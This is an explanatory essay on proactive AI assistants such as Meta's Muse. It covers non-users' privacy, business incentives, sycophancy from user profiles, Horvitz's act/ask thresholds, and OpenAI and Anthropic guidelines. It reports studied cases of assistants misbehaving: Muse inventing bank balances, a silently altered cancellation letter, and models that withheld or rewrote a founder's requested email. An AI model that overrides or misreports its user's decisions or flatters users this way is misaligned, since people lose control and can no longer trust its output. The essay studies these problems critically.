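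When a user asks Muse to forget something, the message in which she mentioned it may stay in the chat. Muse is instructed not to point this out, so she might reasonably believe the information is gone. Meta plans to offer encryption that would prevent even its own staff from reading users' data, but hadn't done so when TIME published its article.

The instructions are also meant to build a closer relationship with users. Muse is supposed to pick up inside jokes, and it must never call itself an AI in voice conversations. A friendlier assistant may also have more influence on users, since trust increased the recommenders' influence in the music experiment.

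Meta deserves some credit for letting users read all this, since few companies show customers what they have inferred about them, though TIME doubts that most users know the files exist. The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to do, which may differ from what it does. Nobody outside the company has measured how accurate the profiles are or how much the nudges change what people do.

### People who never signed up

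If Ruth used Muse, it would keep a page about her friend Colin, even though he doesn't use it. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that non-users like Colin have no way to opt out.

Choosing his friends carefully probably wouldn't prevent this. In early October Muse had 4 million users, about 1.5% of American adults. If they were spread evenly, someone with 100 contacts had a 78% chance of knowing at least one. Several agents may each store a different description of him, none of which he can correct.

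Meta describes this as information about others that users "choose to share". Some of it seems harmless. Colin told Ruth he was vegetarian so she would remember it when she cooked, and an assistant that reminds her is doing what he wanted. But if he wrote to her about his divorce, he was asking for sympathy and didn't expect software to file it under disputes. On Nissenbaum's theory, these are different flows of information, and Ruth's permission doesn't determine whether either is appropriate. Every control Meta mentions belongs to the user, in this case Ruth, although Colin has more to lose from the page about his divorce than she does.

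### Messages that unnerved Meta's own staff

Some of the first people to complain about Muse worked for Meta. Ma's Fortune article relays a Reuters report based on the employees' posts on an internal forum. One employee got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and wrote that she had certainly not given Muse access to other apps. Another was asking about tides for a fishing trip when Muse added the balances of two bank accounts.

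A member of Meta's AI team replied that Muse seemed to be hallucinating, or producing plausible but invented statements. He blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and said the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. The bank balances may therefore not have been real, which somewhat eases the privacy concern. But an assistant that invents a reason to write is worse than one that writes too often, because a user can ignore a needless reminder but may act on a false balance.

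Muse probably saw the Signal message in the phone's notifications, which can show the start of an encrypted message, so it wouldn't have needed to break the encryption. One employee found that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android, but a Meta spokesperson said that users must opt in. The spokesperson also said that employees test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have.

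Members of the public have complained too. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard. Muse agreed to a poor price, gave the buyer his home address, and didn't tell him that the buyer had arrived. He had asked for the sale, but Muse mispredicted what he would accept in carrying it out.

Such stories show what can go wrong but not how often it does, because people rarely write to newspapers when an assistant successfully moves an appointment.

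### Who pays for the assistant

Those prompts to engage users between sessions raise the question of what a company gains when its assistant starts a conversation.

Muse is free for most uses, with paid plans for people who want more. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Suppose the cut is 2% and Ruth's dishwasher breaks. If Muse arranges a £90 repair, Meta earns £1.80. If it orders a new machine for £400, Meta earns £8, and if it finds a video that shows her how to clear the filter, Meta earns nothing. Meta therefore has an incentive to sell her the new machine, even if it keeps her data out of its advertising system. It also has reason to recommend the repair if it wants to keep her as a customer for years, but software trained on revenue might still recommend the new machine.

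Dots come with a subscription, so OpenAI earns the same from Ruth whether or not she buys a dishwasher. But it could gain by doing less for her than she would like, as long as she renews. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that Dots need a lot of computing power, so a subscriber who asks for little is cheaper to serve than one who asks for a lot.

Other companies' interests can also narrow the choice. Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, so Muse can't order Ruth's favourite tablets there even if they are cheapest on Amazon, however well it predicts what she wants.

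### Experiments with assistants that speak first

Complaints come from people upset enough to make them. Experiments can show how a wider group reacts, though so far they have been small.

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) studied people who are bored with a feed but can't say what they would prefer. They gave 28 young adults feeds in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. For half of them, an assistant waited a while, then described the feed, mentioned a habit such as pausing on travel posts, and offered three or four options to click. It then gradually mixed in new posts. The other half had a chat panel running the same language model, which asked how it could help and waited for a reply.

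| Average result | Assistant waited | Assistant spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of how proactive it was (1–7) | 4.18 | 5.61 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 4.89 | 5.14 |
| Feeling of agency (1–7) | 4.07 | 5.43 |
| Effort (1–7) | 4.52 | 2.74 |
| Categories of post viewed | 4.1 | 7.4 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in people's sense of control. The researchers regard that exception as important, because people didn't feel less in control when the assistant spoke first. But with 14 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of one point.

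The two versions differed not only in whether the assistant or the user spoke first, but also in that the proactive one offered options to click while the other gave users an empty box. Several people couldn't think what to type in the box. An assistant that waited for a tap and then offered the same options might have done just as well. The proactive version was also fairly unobtrusive, since it began with a floating button that people could ignore. Both researchers work for Xiaohongshu, the social media company whose posts filled the feeds.

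Nine of the 12 people interviewed in an earlier round preferred an assistant that spoke up after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in one they had to summon, and one person compared an assistant that commented after every refresh to "someone looking over my shoulder". They also wanted fewer interruptions when they were concentrating, such as when comparing products.

One of them was surprised that the assistant had noticed a habit of pausing on travel posts. The assistant had inferred an interest the person had never voiced, much as Meta asks Muse to do, and people in the study seemed to enjoy this. The assistant told them what it had noticed and asked what they wanted to do. A liking for travel is also not very sensitive. The posts covered 14 subjects, including pets, skincare and parenting, but not news or politics, so the study can't show whether people would welcome being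 told that they tend to pause on posts about immigration.

People seem to welcome proactive help less at work. Ghosh and colleagues showed 50 people videos of a team meeting in which an AI system was either more or less competent and either more or less proactive. People generally felt that the work was more their own and more meaningful when the system was less proactive, and also when it was less competent. The participants only imagined doing the job, and someone with a deadline might feel differently. Still, the result fits Sunstein's point that people can lose something when a system spares them effort, since many people take pride in their work in a way they don't in a chore like clearing a stale feed.

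### Learning from invented people

If a proactive assistant's first mistakes make it seem intrusive, people may switch it off. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to solve this problem by having the assistant practise on fictional people.

Researchers used language models to play 1,000 characters, whose backgrounds were chosen to match census data, and simulated a week of daily life for each. The characters reacted to an assistant's interruptions, and the researchers sorted the preferences they expressed into five groups: when to interrupt, which subjects matter most, how much to do without asking, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to the setting. They trained an assistant on these reactions. It then adapted to each real user using simple feedback, on the user's own device and without retraining. Meta collects lessons from its customers' private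 conversations, but a company using this method wouldn't need to.

The researchers also tested the assistant on 34 real people, using scenarios like those on a phone. They preferred its responses to those of the untailored versions more often than not, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions.

The simulation can't show how people would react to the assistant in their own lives. A simulated character can state that a reminder was badly timed, but it doesn't live with the consequences. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated behaviour depends on the underlying model and on how researchers write the characters. They checked that the characters' days matched real statistics on how people spend their time, but a character with a realistic schedule can still react unrealistically to an interruption. If language models tend to portray people as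 more patient than they are, an assistant trained on these simulated reactions will interrupt too much. A simulated week is also too short to show whether anyone would come to depend on the assistant or regret using it. The 34 volunteers' responses are therefore better evidence than those of the 1,000 characters, though the volunteers were also responding to scenarios.

### One profile for soap, news and politics

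The surveys found that people's acceptance of prediction varies by domain, but a single assistant can cover several domains without separating them. OpenAI's release notes for autumn 2026 alone describe ChatGPT features for bank accounts, credit scores, health records, clothes shopping, email and calendars. People can also talk to ChatGPT about the news.

Suppose Ruth's assistant has read in an email that her mother is waiting for a hip operation, and has made a note of it. That note could affect several tasks.

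| Ruth's request | What the assistant might do because of the note |
|---|---|
| Do the weekly shop | Suggest a grab rail for her mother's bath |
| Summarise the news | Put stories about hospitals first |
| Explain how the parties differ | Begin with their plans for waiting times |

She would probably be grateful for the grab rail. The news summary is fairly safe if the note affects only the choice of topic. But the answer about the parties uses her mother's operation much as the party's advertisement did. Unlike with the advertisement, she asked for the answer and no party paid for it, so EU rules on political advertising probably wouldn't apply.

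Ruth is also less likely to notice. She can recognize an advertisement, and she knows that a party wants her vote. But if her assistant begins with hospitals, she may conclude that the parties disagree mainly about hospitals.

A company could prevent this by keeping separate notes for separate purposes, so that nothing from her email reached a political answer. But some people would find the answer more useful with the note. For example, a woman who asks which party would do most for her mother wants the assistant to use the note about her mother's hip.

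### Does a profile make an assistant agree with its user?

A profile can also reveal what Ruth would like to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters people or agrees with them more than the facts justify.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues tested this in 2025 using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They compared models' personal advice and explanations of political topics with and without that history. The models tended to agree with users more when they had the history, though the effect varied by model. The largest increases came when they had a summary of the user like those that memory features produce. Political explanations moved towards a user's outlook only when the model could correctly infer it.

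That condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because an assistant with access to years of email has far more information about a user than two weeks of chat would provide. But 38 people is a small sample, and the models have since been replaced. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. It explained that the training had relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreement. It added that memory sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

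In the chatbot experiments, tailoring arguments to the person did little to make them more persuasive, but an assistant that agrees with Ruth doesn't need to persuade her. If it tells supporters of the hospital booking scheme that the scheme works and opponents that it doesn't, both groups become more confident without learning anything about the scheme.

People may encourage assistants to agree with them. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which data analysts preferred an AI assistant's suggestions when these matched their own analysis. An assistant that records which messages get a good response could similarly learn to send Ruth messages that match her politics, even if its makers wanted it to be neutral.

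The assistant could also use its information about Ruth to disagree with her well, for instance by choosing the kind of trusted source that Levy defends. Xie and Qi cite an experiment by Ian Drosos and colleagues in which unrequested challenges from an AI system restored some of the critical thinking that ordinary AI help had reduced. But Ruth might answer such challenges less often than other messages, and the assistant might then send fewer of them.

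## When an assistant should act, ask or hold back

When Ruth's assistant predicts that she will miss her dentist appointment, it can rebook it, ask whether she wants it to, or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz showed how a program could choose among these options when it isn't sure what its user wants. Bilge Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents the paper to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

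Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tested the method in LookOut, a scheduling helper for the company's email program. Each time a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that she would want her calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the chance was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the chance was moderate, it asked first, and if the chance was low, it did nothing.

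### Two thresholds

Let *p* be the chance that Ruth wants the action. Acting, asking and holding back each have one value if she wants the action and another if she doesn't, and the expected value of each option is the average of the two, weighted by *p*. Horvitz plots the three expected values against *p* as straight lines and picks the option whose line is highest at a given *p*. The thresholds are the values of *p* where the best option changes.

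To keep the algebra simple, we count doing nothing as zero and assume that answering a question is the same burden for Ruth whether she says yes or no. Let *b* be the benefit of an action she wants, *c* the harm of one she doesn't want, and *k* the burden of a question.

| | If she wants it | If she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | *b* − *k* | −*k* | *pb* − *k* |
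| Act | *b* | −*c* | *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* |

The assistant should ask rather than do nothing when the expected benefit, *pb*, is greater than the bother of a question, *k*, which means when *p* is above *k*/*b*. It should act rather than ask when the expected damage from a mistake, (1 − *p*)*c*, is less than *k*, which means when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*c*.

Here are some invented values for reordering soap and for sending Colin a sympathetic message about his divorce in Ruth's name.

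| | Soap | Message to Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if she wants it (*b*) | £1.00 | £2.00 |
| Cost if she doesn't (*c*) | £2.00 | £50.00 |
| Cost of a question (*k*) | £0.20 | £0.20 |
| Ask above | 20% | 10% |
| Act above | 90% | 99.6% |

An assistant that is 95% sure in both cases should order the soap and ask about the message.

If the assistant can't ask, it should order the soap whenever *p* is above 67%, much as in the earlier choice between acting and letting Ruth choose. If asking is little trouble, the threshold rises to 90%, because the assistant no longer has to guess.

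The thresholds also depend on what Ruth is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. If Ruth is in a hurry, failing to help her does more harm, so it can act on weaker evidence. Questions can also be disruptive. If Ruth is driving and a question is as bad for her as losing 60p, the soap thresholds become 60% for asking and 70% for ordering. If a question is worse than losing about 67p, the assistant should either order the soap or do nothing, but never ask.

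### What the calculation leaves out

A 25% chance that Ruth needs soap is enough to justify asking her, with an expected gain of 5p. Ten such questions about ten products would have a total expected gain of 50p, but she would say no to seven or eight of them. She might then stop reading the assistant's messages and miss the one about the dentist. A better calculation would increase *k* with each question she had already answered that day.

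The values are also all Ruth's. The £50 covers her embarrassment if the message goes wrong, but not how Colin feels about getting sympathy that a program wrote. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, describes alignment as balancing four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can therefore go wrong by serving its user at other people's expense. If we add £50 for Colin's feelings, the threshold for sending the message rises to 99.8%, but he still has no say in whether Ruth's assistant writes to him.

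As with delegated votes, the calculation also leaves out losses that build up over many decisions. After five years of letting the assistant answer awkward messages, Ruth may be worse at answering them herself.

More fundamentally, a correct guess may not give the assistant permission to act. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her brother, and her assistant is 99.9% sure that she will forgive him by Saturday. With the same values as for Colin's message, the calculation favours forgiving him on her behalf tonight. Ruth could be furious even if she would have written the same words on Saturday, because forgiving her brother was up to her. We could raise *c* until the calculation favoured waiting, but only because we already knew that the assistant shouldn't send the message. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of the field, also treats predicting accurately and deciding whether to act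 as separate problems.

### Five cases

The six explanations of Ruth's reactions can help where the calculation falls short, though they don't always agree.

| Situation | Sensible default |
|---|---|
| The groceries are running low | Order them, within limits Ruth has set |
| Colin's birthday is coming up | Offer ideas and let her choose |
| It is time for her morning news summary | Send it, without favouring conclusions she would like |
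| She asks how she should vote | Answer from what she says in the conversation |
| It is 11 p.m., when she tends to say yes | Hold back |

Groceries cause the least disagreement, because buying soap is a chore and a mistake does little harm. Someone who emphasises consent would add that Ruth must have switched on automatic orders herself, however good the predictions are. Someone who emphasises interests would ask who gets paid, because a company that takes a cut of every sale also earns money on a packet she didn't need, unless she returns it, and so has a reason to underestimate *c*. A monthly spending limit would help, and so would a rule that the assistant must ask if a price has jumped. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a similar example in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. An agent pays bills automatically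 but checks with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed.

Whether an assistant should choose a gift depends on who it is for. Ruth might happily let it buy a leaving present for a colleague she hardly knows, but Colin would probably like to think that she had chosen his. The assistant might also know that Colin told Ruth in confidence that he can't sleep, and order him a weighted blanket, which he would unwrap in front of his friends. Ruth may have agreed to everything the assistant did, so if only her consent mattered, nothing would be wrong. Contextual integrity explains the problem better, because what Colin told her has reached people he didn't mean to tell. If the assistant offered Ruth several ideas and said where each came from, she could rule out the blanket.

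Ruth asked for the news summary, so it doesn't intrude on her. The assistant can use her data to work out that she cares about hospitals, provided it doesn't pick the reports that would please her. Sunstein would also want her to come across subjects she hadn't chosen, because she votes. But if she has said she wants no politics before breakfast, showing her political stories then would conflict with respecting her consent. Her neighbours have a reason to hope she is well informed, but that doesn't entitle them to edit her summary. As a compromise, the assistant could include the day's main stories by default and let her remove them.

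When a user asks how to vote, refusing to answer would be unhelpful. But the assistant may already have predicted her vote from her reading and shopping, and if it starts with the policies that suit the prediction, its advice will reflect her habits. It would do better to ask what matters to her, then compare the parties on those points using the same facts it would give anyone else. If she mentions her mother's hip operation, the assistant should take it into account because she chose to bring it up. An economist might say that a busy person should be able to get just a party's name, while Elster would want her to hear the case against it. The assistant could give the name first, followed by the strongest objection, which she could choose not to read.

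Like the late-night prompt, Horvitz's LookOut relied on software learning when to approach people. It recorded how long users spent on an email before asking for help. They took longer over longer messages, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly, to reach users when they were ready. Muse could instead use its notes on when a user responds to nudges to approach her when she is too tired to refuse.

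Software that treats every yes as proof that Ruth wanted the offer will then set *p* too high for late evening and bother her more at that hour. As with the shoe shop's returns, it should also count the offers she cancels the next morning. Most of the views count against the late prompt, and since the offer can usually wait until morning, she loses little if the assistant holds back. The exception is the view based on effects on other people, which gives no reason to object if the offer affects only Ruth. The assistant should still send late prompts she has asked for, such as a reminder at eleven to take a pill.

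### Design rules and their costs

These cases suggest several rules for companies that build assistants, each of which makes the product worse in some way.

A company could ask for separate permissions to suggest and to act in each of four areas, such as shopping, messages, news and politics. People who accept recommendations often reject automatic purchases, so permission to suggest shouldn't count as permission to act. But this would mean asking eight questions. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, points out that making people configure a system takes effort and puts those with less time, expertise or confidence at a disadvantage. The assistant could reduce the burden by asking for each permission when it first needs it.

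The assistant shouldn't use shopping or mood data to answer political questions, even if Ruth lets it use them elsewhere. Knowing her mood would help it judge when she is easiest to sway, but would tell it little about which policies she would support. The drawback is that the assistant can't use relevant facts until she mentions them, which she can usually do in a sentence. The rule may be hard to enforce, because a model can guess someone's politics from the way she writes. The company could test for this by asking the same political question from hundreds of invented profiles and comparing the answers.

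For news, an assistant should choose subjects by the reader's interests and reports by how well they represent the evidence. The company could check this by comparing the stories each user saw with all the stories available on the same subject. If supporters of the hospital booking scheme saw mostly successes and opponents saw mostly failures, at least one group's selection would be unrepresentative. Some readers will enjoy news chosen this way less.

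Every unprompted message should also give its reason, such as "Your meeting now clashes with the dentist." Ruth can then correct a mistake, and the company can't easily act on a reason it would be ashamed to show her, such as "You agree to more at this hour." But a reason can embarrass her if someone else sees her phone, and the stated reason may not be the real one. Warnings also failed to protect people from slanted writing assistants, so giving reasons can't replace limits on what the assistant does.

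If mistakes are easy to undo, the assistant can do more without asking. If free collection of unwanted soap cuts *c* from £2 to 50p, the threshold for ordering soap falls from 90% to 60%. A ten-minute delay before a message goes out would give Ruth time to stop it, though her urgent messages would arrive late. Even so, Ruth may keep soap she didn't want because returning it is a nuisance, and she can't take back a message once Colin has read it.

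### The case for asking less

Some people would find an assistant that followed all these rules maddening. Thirty questions a day at 20 seconds each take ten minutes, which may be more time than the assistant saves. If Ruth has decided to hand over her shopping, constant questions about it are also what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. OpenAI (2025) also wanted to avoid being paternalistic, which is partly why it made as many rules as possible in an earlier version of the Model Spec weak defaults, which a user can override without saying so.

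In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) measured what can happen when an assistant pauses to ask. In a simulated scenario, 360 Americans invested $10,000 in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. The lead investor then pulled out $6,000. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 88.3% of people sent it. When it first asked whether they wanted to hear its opinion or go straight ahead, 60.7% sent one, about as few as when it openly resisted.

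Part of the fall may be good for users, some of whom may have been glad of the chance to think again. In the group that got the question, 57% ended up wanting to suspend the investment rather than cancel it, compared with 43% of those whose assistant just wrote the letter. Yang still regards the lost letters as a drawback and recommends that assistants pause only when the stakes justify it.

The case for asking fewer questions is strong when the assistant is buying soap and much weaker when it is messaging friends. Ruth can give standing permission for groceries, and the assistant can save its minor questions for a single list at the end of the day. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds, so someone who hated questions could have fewer. But if Ruth tells her assistant to decide everything from now on, she probably hasn't agreed to things she hasn't thought of, such as forgiving her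 brother.

### Approval and control

Someone who gets many approval requests may start to tap "yes" without reading them. Yang's experiment gives a reason to doubt the claim, often made by companies, that a final click proves the user is in control.

For one group of 60 people, the assistant appeared to obey but wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without marking the change. Participants could read the whole letter on the screen and then send it, hold it or ask for changes. Forty-five sent the suspension letter, seven sent a proper cancellation, and eight sent nothing. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

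The other 34 said they now wanted to suspend, but Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so it is hard to tell why. They may have noticed the change and liked it, or adjusted their answer to fit what they had sent. Many would probably have changed their minds anyway, as 43% did when the assistant followed instructions. People also rated the assistant that switched the letters as no more pushy than the one that followed instructions.

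The setting may have made it harder for participants to stay in control than it would be in real life. They couldn't edit the letter themselves, no real money was at stake, and the researcher had written all the assistant's replies in advance. But real models did something similar in another of Yang's experiments. Six models each discussed a company's planned stock market listing with a simulated founder, who then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay. Developers have since replaced several of these models, and the result comes from a single scripted conversation, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

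An assistant could do the same to Ruth with good intentions. Suppose she asks it to decline her cousin's wedding invitation, and it has noted that she usually regrets missing family events. It instead writes that she hopes to come, and she glances at the message and taps "send". She might enjoy the wedding, but the assistant has made the decision for her, and because she tapped "send", neither of them notices.

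Yang recommends that an assistant making any important departure from its instructions point it out separately from the document and get separate approval for it. In Ruth's case, the assistant could write the refusal she asked for and add a line above it: "You were sorry to miss the last two weddings. Do you still want to decline?" Ruth would have to answer one more question, but she would know what she was approving.

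### What developers have published

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One value is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

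The new version directly addresses the problem of the correct guess. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants a model to consider what a user might regret, such as an angry email, and to help her reflect. But the model mustn't treat its prediction of her eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". By this standard, the assistant may remind Ruth about the last two weddings but may not accept the invitation for her.

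In the section on memory, Cornelißen reports that models shouldn't use information about someone merely because they have it, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. Models should distinguish a user's statements from their own inferences, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask.

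OpenAI also adopts the term "contextual integrity". In its example, a woman has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. According to *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026), the message must not reveal the pregnancy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. It would be harder to decide whether the assistant should suggest a restaurant that doesn't serve raw fish or much wine, since her colleagues might guess why.

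OpenAI's 2025 version ruled out using its models for manipulation, undermining human autonomy or "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that these limits haven't changed. OpenAI had also told its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to be objective by default. Those instructions fit the suggested answer to Ruth's question about voting, in which the assistant gives her and her neighbour the same facts.

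Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a different approach but leads to similar conclusions. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's decisions about their own lives and influence them only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A prompt timed for when Ruth is too tired to refuse would fail this test. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer opinions.

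The constitution also accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. This standard resembles Frankfurt's account of autonomy, but to apply it Claude has to predict what someone would endorse. A person who is happy to have an assistant write all her difficult messages might think differently after five years, and neither she nor Claude can be sure now whether she will.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The documents may also not cover decisions that a company makes outside the model. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit them. But separate software might decide when to notify Ruth, and it could send her an honest message written by the model at 11 p.m. Researchers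 could check for this if companies released how many unprompted offers users accepted at each hour of the day and how many of those they cancelled the next morning.
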